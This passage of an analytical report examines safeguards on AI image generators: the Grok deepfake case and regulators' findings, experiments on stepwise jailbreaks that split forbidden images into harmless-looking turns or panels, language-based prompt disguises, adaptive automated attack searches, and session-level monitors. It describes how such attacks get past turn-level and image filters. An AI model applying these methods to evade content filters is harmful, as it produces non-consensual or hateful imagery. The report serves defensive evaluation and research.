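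Bouchaud and Semenzin consider the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. But the error message could have pushed the figure up. Someone who gets an error may reword the request and try again, and each new wording would still be counted after duplicates were removed. If people with sexual requests were more persistent than people who wanted to remove a background, their requests would be over-represented. The researchers deliberately recorded nothing that could identify users, which protected privacy but makes it impossible to count people instead of requests.

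The figures also describe the users of one kind of tool, not the general public, since an unfiltered app may attract people whom other products have refused. Such apps are a problem for commercial developers too, because a better filter on Grok or ChatGPT protects people from misuse of that product but has no effect on models that anyone can run elsewhere.

### Regulators on the timing of safeguards

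The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada gave the most detailed official account of when xAI added its safeguards. In its final findings of 11 June 2026, the office concluded that X Corp. and xAI had broken federal privacy law and had released the image tools without properly assessing the risks or building in robust safeguards. The commissioner wrote that the companies could likely have prevented the harmful images and still offered image editing if they had taken these steps before launch.

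This claim about what might have happened is a judgement that the commissioner did not test by experiment. The Reuters comparison makes it plausible, since three rival products offered at the time refused nearly identical requests. The companies' documents support the narrower finding about risk assessment. In its privacy assessment, xAI rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk, given its existing safeguards, and did not consider that large numbers of users might make them. xAI introduced Grok Imagine in July 2025, but X Corp. did not update its assessment of an older image model to cover it until March 2026.

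The companies said they started a crisis protocol on 28 December, but introduced the main technical restrictions more than ten days later. X Corp. told the commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner replied that it was unclear what total had halved. xAI supplied no figures on how well its measures had worked on the website and app, where outsiders had found Grok least restricted.

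X Corp. and xAI disagreed with the findings. They said that intimate images made without consent have no place on their platforms and that they were taking all reasonable steps. They also argued that users are mainly responsible for what they generate. The commissioner rejected that argument because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as a business.

The commissioner recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could show that its safeguards were sufficient. The companies declined, but accepted annual audits by an independent third party and promised quarterly reports with statistics. xAI also said it had improved its detection of requests to remove clothing and had begun testing a system that considers the context of a user's prompts. This system could help against escalation if the context includes earlier turns, but xAI did not say whether it does. The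 commissioner welcomed the new measures but considered the complaint unresolved because the companies had not yet shown that the measures worked.

In the European Union, X had a legal duty to assess the risks of its platform before the scandal. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that none of the three annual risk reports X had produced mentioned Grok. Vergnolle argues that they should have covered it because Grok was either part of X or closely enough connected to it. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January and had not reached a decision when she wrote in December.

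Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has not reached a decision either. It opened its case against X on 12 January. In February it announced that its researchers would test X and Grok from accounts of their own, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom has since narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, after X fixed separate problems with children's access to pornography, according to the latest update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), dated 14 October. By then Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice of contravention, which would set out its case against the company, and it promised another update before the end of the year.

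Even if Ofcom rules against X, the least restricted ways to generate images with Grok may be unaffected. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, so it is investigating the social network and not the developer of the image generator. AI Forensics pointed out a similar gap in the European rules for large platforms, which did not cover Grok's website and app in January.

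## Controlled experiments on requests made in steps

The case reports and field tests did not systematically compare a request made in steps with the same request made all at once, so they cannot show how much the steps contribute. A few controlled experiments give better evidence on this, although the most direct comparison used models from 2024. Several of the experiments also tested defences, including one that checks the whole session instead of only the latest turn.

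### What a check on one turn cannot see

A turn-level check uses only the current turn to decide whether to block a request. If xₜ is what the user submits at turn t, the check is a function f(xₜ) that returns 1 to block and 0 to allow. A session-level check is a function g(x₁, …, xₜ) of everything the user has submitted so far.

Suppose a provider allows pictures of teapots, umbrellas and bicycles, alone or in pairs, but forbids any picture that contains all three. A user asks for a teapot and then adds the other two objects, one at a time.

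| Turn | Object added | f(xₜ) | Objects requested so far | g(x₁, …, xₜ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teapot | 0 | Teapot | 0 |
| 2 | Umbrella | 0 | Teapot, umbrella | 0 |
| 3 | Bicycle | 0 | Teapot, umbrella, bicycle | 1 |

Better training would not help the turn-level check, f, at turn 3. Another user might start with a picture of an empty street and ask for a bicycle in exactly the same words. Both users submit the same xₜ, so f must return the same result for both. It can either allow the forbidden picture or refuse the bicycle request for everyone.

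A session-level check can tell the two users apart because their earlier turns differ. In principle it never has to do worse than f, since it could ignore the earlier turns and return the same answer as f. In practice, using those turns correctly is harder. If the user had removed the umbrella before adding the bicycle, the picture would be fine, but a check that only collected the names of objects would refuse it. Mistakes also add up for any check that runs at every turn. A check with an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly blocking each turn would interrupt almost 10% of harmless 20-turn sessions.

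Researchers working on text chatbots have been developing session-level checks for some time. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes multi-turn attacks in which the malicious intent "resides in no single message", and it lists several defences that work across turns. One keeps a running estimate of how safe the conversation is, and another looks for the earliest turn at which the harmful capability is complete. *SpecGuard* also argues that nobody had yet defined a multi-turn violation as an explicit rule that a machine can check. Such a rule is easy to write for teapots and bicycles, but one against humiliating somebody would be much harder.

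Real image generators fall somewhere between f and g. ChatGPT's chat model, for example, can rewrite the third prompt as a description of the whole scene, in which case even a turn-level check would find all three objects. A check of the current picture together with the new instruction would also find them. Each check works only if the rewritten prompt or the picture contains the relevant part of the history.

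### Why the finished picture may still pass

The last picture in the example shows a teapot, an umbrella and a bicycle, whatever steps the user took to get it, so the image layer should catch it. If it doesn't, it may have failed to detect an umbrella in the background, or the provider may have made it lenient to avoid blocking legitimate pictures.

Suppose the user puts the three objects in three separate pictures, and the rule forbids showing them one after another. Each picture is allowed and only the sequence breaks the rule, so a check on single pictures is right to pass all three, and making it more accurate would not catch the violation. Consent is similarly difficult to check because no picture shows whether it was given.

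A developer can respond to errors in the image layer by improving it, but if the harm lies in context that no single image carries, the developer has to give some check access to that context.

### The same requests, whole and in steps

*Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) appears to be the first systematic comparison of stepwise and single requests. The researchers tested the image services of GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Annotators wrote requests for forbidden images in nine categories, and the researchers kept 150 that all four systems refused. They then used a language model to help turn these into 1,070 stepwise cases, about seven per request. Newer models have superseded all four systems, so the results do not describe current filters.

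For comparison, the researchers took 50 of the original requests and tried five known ways of disguising a request in a single prompt. The table gives the best of those five for each system.

| System | Best single-prompt method | Stepwise, per case | Stepwise, per original request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 14% | 55% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 62% | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 6% | 33% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 28% | 60% |

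Wang and colleagues compare the last column with the first, which probably overstates the stepwise method's advantage. Each original request had several stepwise versions, and the last column seems to count a request as successful if any of them worked. The rate per case is a fairer comparison because it gives each method one chance at a time. That rate is still roughly three to five times the rate of the best single-prompt method, so the steps probably did make a difference.

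The plain requests had a success rate of zero, but only because the researchers had discarded every request that a system accepted. Some of the remaining 150 might have passed on another try. Resending each plain request seven times would have shown how much of the gap came from the steps and how much from the extra attempts. The same problem affects a follow-up test, in which the researchers split 50 failed cases into more steps. Success rose with the number of steps, but they did not report resending the shorter versions as a control.

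The kind of image requested also limits what the experiment can show. In more than 80% of cases, the request was for a picture containing an offensive or threatening slogan. A slogan is legible in the finished image, so a good image layer could have caught it, and these successes mostly reflect filter errors. Sexualised pictures of real people, the main concern with Grok, raise questions of identity and consent that slogans do not.

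Wang and colleagues say the safeguards fail because they focus on the current turn and give more weight to the wording of the request than to the picture it will produce. Their defence addresses the second problem by requiring the system to describe the picture and decide whether it is safe before drawing anything.

The test used 40 cases that had got past all four systems. Asking only for a description stopped at most 3% of the cases on the two OpenAI systems and about half on the two Gemini systems. Asking only for a safety decision stopped 90% to 98%, and asking for both stopped 93% to 100%. The systems could apparently identify most of these pictures as forbidden when prompted to check.

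Wang and colleagues did not test the defence on any harmless requests. A system that refused everything would have scored 100%, so the results do not show whether the defence made the systems better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just more likely to refuse. The researchers acknowledge that the defence also slows down every request, because the system has to write a description first.

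*An indicator for effectiveness of text-to-image guardrails utilizing the Single-Turn Crescendo Attack* (Kwartler, Bagan and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of guardrails on DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI model. Crescendo is an attack on text models that escalates over several turns, and the single-turn version compresses the escalation into one prompt. The single-turn version raised the share of violating outputs from 1.3% to 18.5%, although DALL-E 3 still refused 58.4% of the prompts. The researchers also sent the prompts to Flux Schnell, which refused none of them, and its share of violating outputs rose from 18.1% to 42.7%. The rewritten prompts therefore produced more violating images even when there were no refusals to evade, so evasion explains only part of the increase on DALL-E 3.

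### Hateful stories made of harmless pictures

In both experiments, a successful attack ended in a single forbidden picture. The picture stories that Leng and colleagues studied are closer to the example with three separate pictures, because the hateful meaning comes from the order of the panels.

The researchers began with 4,151 public posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, collected over two weeks in March 2026. Two annotators looked for posts that told a story in at least two parts and whose point was clear only when the parts were read together. They kept the 64 that targeted a social group or vulnerable population. The researchers removed nine that involved the sexualisation of minors and rewrote each of the other 55 as a series of prompts. Nearly four fifths of the resulting test cases targeted Black, East Asian or Jewish people.

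Each story exists in English and Chinese and in three visual styles, which makes 330 versions in all. The researchers ran every version three times on each of five models, for 990 sessions per model. People then judged whether each completed set of pictures conveyed the hateful message. In the last column below, sessions without a full set of pictures count as failed attacks.

| Model | Completed sessions, out of 990 | Hateful, share of completed | Hateful, share of all sessions |
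|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Image | 968 | 80.4% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Image | 935 | 97.9% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Image | 945 | 98.6% | 94% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 940 | 82.9% | 79% |
| GPT Image 2 | 929 | 99.0% | 93% |

GPT Image 2 has the highest headline rate, but it also had the most incomplete sessions. When all sessions are counted, Gemini 3.1 Image has a slightly higher rate. Some of the incomplete sessions may be due to ordinary faults rather than refusals.

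Gemini 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 look safer than their successors mainly because they were bad at writing Chinese. Some stories depend on words inside the picture, such as a sign or a speech bubble, and these two models often produced gibberish when the words were in Chinese. Their rates were 97% and 99% in English but only 64% and 66% in Chinese. The newer models can write both languages, so they lack this accidental protection.

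The researchers did not test what happened when a user asked for the whole story in one prompt, so the experiment cannot show that splitting a story defeats a refusal, which Wang and colleagues tried to show for single pictures. It does show that stories requested in pieces pass almost every time. This is not very surprising, since the researchers wrote each prompt to look ordinary, but it confirms that the safeguards behind these models rarely connected one turn with the next. The researchers also used their own definition of hateful content. A provider might disagree about some of the stories, although the two main annotators gave the same label 95% of the time.

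### A monitor that reads the whole session

Leng and colleagues next tested existing detectors on the finished stories, using 969 hateful sets of pictures and 990 harmless ones. Each harmless story kept the setting and most of the characters of a hateful one but changed the meaning, so a detector could not succeed by looking for particular people or places. The two important measures are recall, the share of hateful stories a detector flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless stories it flags.

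Most specialised safety tools missed nearly all of the hateful stories. OpenAI's moderation service detected 7.3% of them, the open filter Llama Guard 4 detected 1.4%, and LlavaGuard, another open filter, detected none. Q16, an older image classifier, detected 34.9% but also flagged 8.1% of the harmless stories. Two general-purpose models did better without special training. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected about half of the hateful stories, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite detected about two thirds.

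All of these detectors received the complete story, either as one tall image or as a series of panels. Access to the whole session is therefore necessary but not sufficient. In the earlier notation, a developer can feed the full history into g and still get a useless answer if the model behind g cannot infer how one panel changes the meaning of another.

The researchers' own defence puts a monitor between the user and the image generator. At every turn, the monitor uses Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to check whether all the prompts so far reveal hateful intent. If the model detects such intent, the monitor ends the session before the generator draws the next picture. It caught 107 of 110 hateful prompt sequences (97.3%) and wrongly stopped 2 of 110 harmless ones (1.8%). When the user supplied the first picture, which the monitor also had to interpret, its recall fell to 92.6%, and it stopped none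 of the 990 harmless stories.

Leng and colleagues used a separate model as the judge because image generators do this poorly. One that they tested classified only 68 of 100 stories correctly, partly because it often drew a picture instead of answering.

They also developed checks for platforms that have the finished pictures but not the prompts. One asks Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to describe the story before judging it. On stories presented as a single tall image, this raised recall from 66.7% to 80.2% and cut false positives from 3.1% to 0.3%. For another check, the researchers trained a small open model on 200 hateful and 200 harmless stories. Training raised its recall from 25.9% to 78.9%, but also raised its false-positive rate from 0.4% to 5.9%. It did almost as well on stories outside its training set, with a recall of 76.7% and a false-positive rate of 7.1%, which suggests it had not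 just memorised the training stories.

The monitor's higher recall could come from reading the session as it unfolds, from reading the prompts, or from both. The prompts state in words what each picture is supposed to contain, while the checks on finished pictures have to infer it. The most informative comparison would give the same model each prompt on its own (f) and then the whole series (g), but Leng and colleagues do not report that test. The gain from the earlier turns is probably large, given how ordinary the separate prompts look, but nobody has measured it.

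The false-positive rate of 1.8% is also uncertain. With 2 errors in 110 harmless sequences, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 6.4%. The sequences are not fully independent, because they are 55 stories in two languages. The stories had at most five panels, so a monitor that checks every turn of a much longer session would have more chances to produce a false positive.

Even a low false-alarm rate could stop many harmless sessions on a popular product. If one session in 10,000 were a hateful story, then out of a million sessions the monitor would catch about 97 of the 100 hateful ones and wrongly stop about 18,000 others. Only about one in 190 of the stopped sessions would be hateful. This estimate is pessimistic because the harmless stories in the test closely resembled hateful ones, and most real sessions do not. A provider could also respond to a flag with a slower, more careful check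 instead of ending the session.

### Two layers for political images

*PC2* (Choi, Seo and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a developer combines a text defence with an image defence. The attack it studied mostly uses a single disguised prompt rather than escalating requests.

The researchers wrote 240 prompts that placed 36 public figures in false and politically inflammatory scenes. ChatGPT refused every prompt in plain form on all three models tested. Disguised versions succeeded for 86% of the prompts on GPT-4o, 68% on GPT-5 and 76% on GPT-5.1. An attempt counted as a success only if the picture showed both the intended scene and a recognisable likeness of the intended person. The tests date from November 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced the image model.

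The disguise exploits differences in how filters handle languages, so the text defence converts each request into one relevant language. This alone cut the success rate to between 14% and 18%. The disguised prompts that still worked described people and symbols without naming them, so translation could not restore the names.

For the image layer, Choi and colleagues used LlavaGuard, the open filter that found none of the hateful stories. Under its standard rules, it caught 33 of 207 violating pictures, often because of a hate symbol rather than the political scene. When the researchers gave it written rules about political figures, without retraining it, it caught 99 of the 207 (48%) and wrongly flagged 1 of 207 harmless pictures.

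The researchers tested the two layers together on the full set of 240 prompts. The text defence left 44 successful attacks, and the image filter caught 16 of those. The remaining 28 are 11.7% of the prompts, down from 86% with neither defence. Most of the improvement came from the text defence, which makes sense because the researchers designed it around this particular disguise. The image filter caught only 36% of the pictures that reached it, compared with 48% when it worked alone. With only 44 pictures, that difference could be chance, but it could also mean that the attacks hardest for one layer to catch tend to be hard for the other.

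The pictures that the image filter missed show both problems described earlier. Sometimes the filter made a mistake, such as describing a head of state as a man in a suit. In other cases, the picture did not contain the information the filter needed. A photograph of a politician holding up a slogan may be a fabrication or an ordinary news picture, depending on whether the politician holds that view.

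Choi and colleagues also tried Google's Nano Banana Pro, which produced 77% of the images from the plain prompts and only slightly more, 85%, with the disguise. The attack had little filtering to get around, as with the unfiltered editing models on Hugging Face.

### What the defences inspect and what they cost

The table compares the defences on the attacks that each team used. The rates do not rank the defences, because a slogan, a hateful story and a fake political photograph are different problems.

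| Defence | What it inspects | Effect on attacks | Harmless cases wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe and judge before drawing | The planned picture, as the system describes it | Stopped 93–100% | Not measured |
| Session monitor | All prompts so far | Stopped 97% | 1.8% |
| Session monitor with an uploaded picture | The first picture and all prompts so far | Stopped 93% | 0% |
| Describe and judge afterwards | All finished pictures together | Caught 77–80% | 0–0.3% |
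| Trained story detector, on new stories | All finished pictures together | Caught 77% | 7.1% |
| Translation into one language | The current request | Cut success from 86% to 18% | Not measured |
| Image filter with political rules | One finished picture | Caught 48% | 0.5% |
| Translation and image filter together | The current request and one finished picture | Cut success from 86% to 12% | Not measured |

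The missing figures matter most for defences that change how a system handles every request. Translation could distort a harmless prompt or make it look more political than it is, but Choi and colleagues checked for false alarms only in the image filter. Their harmless pictures, such as a politician standing in front of the public, were also fairly easy cases, and satire and news illustrations would be a harder test.

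The session monitor has the best combination of measured results, but it requires the provider to keep each user's prompts and run another model at every turn. A social network that receives only the finished pictures cannot use it. The network would have to check the pictures instead, which has lower recall and works only if someone posts the whole story together.

None of these defences was tested against an attacker who knew about it. Wang and colleagues reran cases that had succeeded before the defence existed, Leng and colleagues used fixed series of prompts, and Choi and colleagues reused their original disguised prompts. Because these attacks did not adapt to the defences, the results are best read as upper limits on how well the defences would work against someone trying to get around them. *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a multi-turn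 attack that adapted whenever a filter blocked it. On a simulated system, the attack succeeded on about 34% of prompts, on average, when filters checked both the text and the finished picture, compared with 45% when they checked only the text.

A session monitor would probably make such an attack harder, because rewording one turn does not remove the earlier turns from the record. But it covers only one session, so it would miss escalation spread across several users, as in the threads on X.

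## Automated tests of commercial image generators

In April 2026, OpenAI published a test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 that used a fixed list of several thousand prompts. In September, the security company White Circle published a test of the same model in which a program adjusted its prompts based on what had worked. In both tests, violating images got past the filters in a small share of attempts. On newer models, the two companies got opposite results.

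### OpenAI's count for Images 2.0

OpenAI used 3,112 prompts designed to produce images that break its rules on subjects such as violence and sexual content. A grading model judged which images broke the rules, and OpenAI then checked which of those each filter would have caught. The table gives caught and missed images as percentages of the violating images.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
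| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0% of all) | 464 (6.7% of all) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by at least one layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both layers | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe output, share of all images | 99.1% | 99.2% |

In thinking mode, 6.7% of images violated the rules and the filters missed 12.5% of those, so about 0.8% of all images (6.7% × 12.5%) were both violating and missed. The other 99.2% were either harmless or caught. In instant mode, 22.0% of images violated the rules and the filters missed 3.9% of those, or about 0.9% of all images (22.0% × 3.9%).

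The two modes reach nearly the same result in different ways. In thinking mode, the model turns most forbidden requests into harmless pictures, so the filters have less to catch. In instant mode, the model draws more of what the prompt asks for, and the filters stop nearly all of it.

The miss rate still matters because a jailbreak may get around the training that makes the model draw something harmless. If a jailbreak raised the share of violating images in thinking mode to the 22% found in instant mode, and the filters still missed one in eight, unsafe images would make up 2.8% of the output instead of 0.8%. A buyer could not predict this increase from the safe-output figure alone.

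A high safe rate can also come from frequent refusals. If a system refused 90 of 100 prompts and produced one image for each of the other ten, five of them unsafe, it would be safe on 95% of prompts even though half of its images broke the rules. Alice, a company that sells AI security services, tested 14 image models on 1,510 adversarial prompts and reported in November 2026 that half of all outputs were unsafe and that high refusal rates hid unsafe images.

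### Whether the layers miss the same images

Two filters give the most protection when they miss different images. In instant mode, the image layer missed 87 of the 685 violating images and the prompt layer missed 156. If these errors were independent, both layers would have missed about 20 of the same images (87 × 156 / 685). They actually missed 27, so the errors overlap somewhat more than chance would predict. The prompt layer missed 31% of the images that the image layer missed, compared with 22% of those that the image layer caught.

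This overlap is modest and could almost be chance. In thinking mode, OpenAI found 58 joint misses, barely more than the 56 the same calculation predicts. Choi and colleagues' much smaller test of political images had raised the possibility that whatever gets past one layer is especially hard for the other to catch. OpenAI's figures suggest the effect is at most small for a broad list of prompts. A user who looks for prompts that get past both layers could produce much more overlap.

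### How far to trust the grader

OpenAI ran the grading model ten times on each image and used the consensus. This reduces random errors, but probably not consistent ones, such as failing to recognise some kind of violation. The card does not report how often the grader agreed with people.

Even a fairly small error of this kind could change the result a lot. If the grader missed one in ten violating images in instant mode, there would be about 76 more violating images than OpenAI counted. If the filters also missed all of these, the unsafe share would rise from 0.9% to 3.3%. This is a worst case, but it is realistic to worry that both would miss the same images, because the grader and the image layer's safety model are both AI models that check pictures against OpenAI's policies.

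The table also doesn't show how many harmless images the filters blocked, so a system could score well simply by refusing more requests. The same was true of Wang and colleagues' test of their defence.

### What repeated tries could add

If every try in instant mode had an independent 27 in 3,112 chance of producing an unsafe image, the chance of at least one would be about 8% after 10 tries and 58% after 100.

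This is only an illustration, because real tries are not independent. Some prompts may get past the filters nearly every time and others never, in which case repeating a prompt helps much less. The table compares three ways the same 27 misses could have happened. In each, a user picks one prompt at random from the list and keeps sending it.

| How prompts might differ | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
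|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has the same 0.87% chance | 0.9% | 8% | 58% |
| One prompt in ten has an 8.7% chance, the rest have none | 0.9% | 6% | 10% |
| 27 prompts always work, the rest never do | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

OpenAI's figures for instant mode are consistent with all three, since it counted only one image per prompt. The thinking-mode test could help tell them apart, because OpenAI ran the same prompts more than once. If the 58 misses came from only a few prompts, repetition would matter little, and the effective sample would be smaller than 464 violating images. OpenAI did not publish how the misses were distributed across prompts.

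Real users also differ from all three cases because they can change their wording after a refusal. They could do better than the 58% if they learn from each failure, but would do worse if OpenAI suspended their accounts after the first few attempts.

The published table scores only images from single prompts, so it gives no violation rate for sessions in which a user edits one picture turn by turn, as in the first ChatGPT flaw that Mindgard reported. Multiplying the single-prompt rate by the number of turns would not give that rate, because the chance of a violation could be quite different at the fifth turn than at the first.

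### OpenAI's test of the next version

OpenAI tested two Images 2.5 models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, alongside Images 2.0. The table gives the share of prompts that led to an unsafe image the filters did not block.

| Model | All categories | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 1.64% | 2.07% |
| GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | 1.41% | 1.04% |
| GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst | 1.09% | 0.52% |

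The newer models did slightly better, but none of the differences from Images 2.0 is statistically significant. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, which would mean four unsafe images from Images 2.0, two from Flare and one from Sunburst. These counts are too small to show an improvement in safety or to rule out a moderate decline.

Images 2.0 scored 1.64% in this test, compared with about 0.9% in the April card. OpenAI may have used harder prompts, a different grader or updated filters for the later test. Because the rate for one product nearly doubled between two tests by its own developer, differences of this size between tests by different organisations are weak evidence that one product is safer than another.

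Safety depended on the filters much more for sexual content than for hateful images. When prompts were meant to produce hateful images, all three models drew a safe picture more than 80% of the time. For sexual content, they did so only 10% to 15% of the time, and the filters blocked nearly everything else. A user who got around the filters would therefore face few other obstacles, so nudity is a good subject for an adaptive test.

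### An adaptive test by White Circle

In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues at White Circle (2026) tested commercial image generators with a program that automatically searches for general approaches to writing prompts. The program keeps the approaches that produce the best results and builds on them, instead of rewording a single prompt. The researchers withheld the successful approaches and prompts.

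For each main target, the program could make 2,500 calls to the image generator to search for approaches, then another 1,500 to use the five best it had found. It sent every prompt three times, so 1,500 calls correspond to about 500 prompts. A prompt counted as a success if it produced at least one violating image.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, graded the images during the search. The researchers then reviewed the apparent successes and kept only explicit violations. The table gives the share of prompts that succeeded in the second stage, when the program was looking for female nudity.

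| Target | Automated grader | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2, default moderation | 5.06% | 3.27% |

Nano Banana 2 is Google's image generator, and GPT-Image-2 is the version of Images 2.0 that OpenAI offers to developers. The 13% rate is for DALL·E 3, which dates from 2023, although some coverage attributed it to ChatGPT, including Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026). GPT-Image-2 had the lowest rate of the three, about a quarter of DALL·E 3's.

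Human reviewers rejected between 35% and 45% of the successes reported by the automated grader. Grader error also matters for earlier studies, many of which relied on weaker graders. When Kharlapenko and colleagues compared several graders with human labels, NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, found 24% of the violations from GPT-Image-2 and 5% of those from Nano Banana 2. InternVL2, a general image model, found 95% of the violations from each generator, but about two thirds of the images it flagged were not violations. One earlier attack method scored 100% with its own grader and 0% with the calibrated one on the same outputs.

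The researchers also reproduced three older attacks, which worked on 92% to 100% of prompts against openly available image models but on none against DALL·E 3. This is good evidence that high success rates in older papers do not apply to commercial products. It is weaker evidence that RISE generally outperforms other attacks, because the researchers had to reconstruct some of them without the original code or data.

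The confirmed rate for GPT-Image-2 comes from only about 16 successful prompts. The researchers give no confidence intervals for the commercial products, but if the 500 prompts were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 2% to 5%. The interval should probably be wider, because all the prompts came from the same five approaches.

The rates also leave out the work of finding those approaches. During the search, only 1.52% of prompts to GPT-Image-2 led to a confirmed violation. Over both stages, the program needed roughly 140 calls for each successful prompt on GPT-Image-2 and 42 on Nano Banana 2. This would be tedious by hand, but a program can do it unattended, and this one wrote its prompts with a publicly available language model. A provider could notice thousands of similar failed requests from one account, but the paper does not examine whether such monitoring would have stopped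 the search.

### The same filter against old and new attacks

Kharlapenko and colleagues also built their own test system from an openly available image model and OpenAI's moderation tools. This let them set how strict the filter was, which outsiders cannot do freely with a commercial product.

Researchers trained one of the older attack programs against a lenient filter setting, where 13% of its images were violations. When they tightened the filter without retraining the program, its violation rate fell to zero. Replaying those prompts as a static test would have made the stricter filter look like a complete fix. But RISE, which searched against the strict filter directly, succeeded on an average of 4.75% of its prompts over three runs, according to the automated grader.

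The 13% is a share of images, while the 4.75% is a share of prompts with three chances each, so comparing them does not show how much protection the stricter filter gave. The fall to zero meant only that the stricter filter stopped the attack that existed at the time. A new search found other attacks that got violating images through.

RISE is adaptive, but it does not test escalation, because the image generator receives each prompt as a separate request with no history. A session monitor like the one Leng and colleagues developed would therefore have no earlier turns to examine. RISE more closely resembles the cycle in which developers patch one jailbreak and attackers find a variant.

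### Weaker agreement outside nudity

The researchers focused on nudity partly because people agree more about what counts as nudity than about the other categories. They measured agreement between their annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa ranged from 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity. For the other four categories on DALL·E 3, it ranged from 0.24 for hate to 0.38 for self-injury.

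Even for nudity, agreement between annotators was only moderate. The annotators had minimal guidance and no detailed examples, so clearer instructions might have improved it. Some pictures are hard to classify in any case, such as one with a red liquid that might be blood.

RISE produced many more violations in most of these categories, but the rates are less certain because the researchers did not review every flagged image. For most results, they multiplied the automated grader's rate by the share of flagged images in a sample that people had confirmed as violations.

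| Category | Nano Banana 2, automated | Nano Banana 2, adjusted | GPT-Image-2, automated | GPT-Image-2, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-injury | 50.5% | 47.0% | 14.3% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 54.9% | 20.9% | 38.1% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 33.6% | 21.3% | 51.7% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 15.0% | 9.0% | 12.3% | 7.4% |

The nudity results can be used to check this adjustment, because people did review those successes. The same multiplication predicts confirmed rates of about 3.4% for GPT-Image-2, 8.8% for Nano Banana 2 and 16.4% for DALL·E 3. The actual rates were 3.3%, 9.5% and 13.3%, so the method seems accurate enough for a rough figure.

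The adjustments for hate and suicide on these two systems each rest on one person's labels of 60 images per run, so they cannot correct for disagreement about the rules themselves. Someone with a narrower idea of hateful content could have arrived at a much lower rate. GPT-Image-2 probably lets through more violent and hateful images than nudity under this kind of attack, but the full ranking of the four categories is less certain.

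### Higher rates for newer versions

After the original tests, White Circle tried newer models from OpenAI and Google and found their safeguards clearly easier to bypass than those of the earlier models, according to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*. EURweb, citing Startup Fortune, gives jailbreak success rates of 20.7% for Nano Banana 2.1 and 7.8% for GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. The RISE paper covers only the earlier models.

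EURweb presents these figures alongside the human-confirmed rates for the older models. By that comparison, both rates more than doubled, but EURweb does not make clear whether people also confirmed the new results. If the new figures come from the automated grader, the fair comparison is with the older automated rates, and the increases are much smaller.

| Comparison | Older rate, confirmed by people | Older rate, automated | Newer rate, method unclear |
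|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 and 2.1 | 9.5% | 15.8% | 20.7% |
| GPT-Image-2 and 2.5-Flare | 3.3% | 5.1% | 7.8% |

If each test used about 500 prompts, a doubling would be too large for chance alone to explain. The smaller increases, from 15.8% to 20.7% and from 5.1% to 7.8%, would be close to what chance could produce. White Circle could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the number of prompts and both rates for the newer models.

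If the increases are real, their cause is unknown. According to Watson, White Circle suggested to Ars Technica that more capable models may be better at following unusual instructions. This is plausible, because an image generator that misunderstands an indirect prompt will often draw something harmless. Leng and colleagues found a similar effect when older models failed to write legible Chinese. TechRadar's *I tested Google Gemini's new Nano Banana 2.1 image generator against ChatGPT* lists better instruction-following among the promised improvements, but this is not evidence that better instruction-following caused more violations.

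White Circle also suggests that developers prioritized new abilities over safeguards. Outsiders cannot judge this from success rates, which would look the same if a developer had worked hard on safeguards and failed. EURweb mentions changes to content moderation as another possible explanation. An unchanged filter might also work less well on the new model's pictures if it had been tuned to the old model's.

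The test may have changed too. Kharlapenko and colleagues note that a search on one system can start from approaches found on another. If White Circle started with what it had learned from the older models, the newer ones faced a better-prepared attack. Luck also affects the results, because a single run may find an unusually good approach. But on the researchers' own test system, repeated runs with the same prompt-writing model gave rates between about 3.7% and 5.6%, so luck alone would probably not double a rate.

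None of these explanations is established. OpenAI and Google did not initially respond to Ars Technica's questions about the results, according to Watson. White Circle sells stress tests and filters for AI systems, so it benefits commercially when developers' safeguards look inadequate. Readers therefore have reason to want the underlying counts, although the human review in the original paper considerably lowered White Circle's own headline rates.

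OpenAI's test of Flare found no significant change in unsafe images from Images 2.0, and a slightly lower rate for sexual content. This does not necessarily contradict White Circle's results. A developer may have dealt with most prompts on a fixed list but left other weaknesses that a search can find. OpenAI's sexual-content test also produced so few unsafe images that it could have missed a real increase.

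### Why the two sets of rates do not compare

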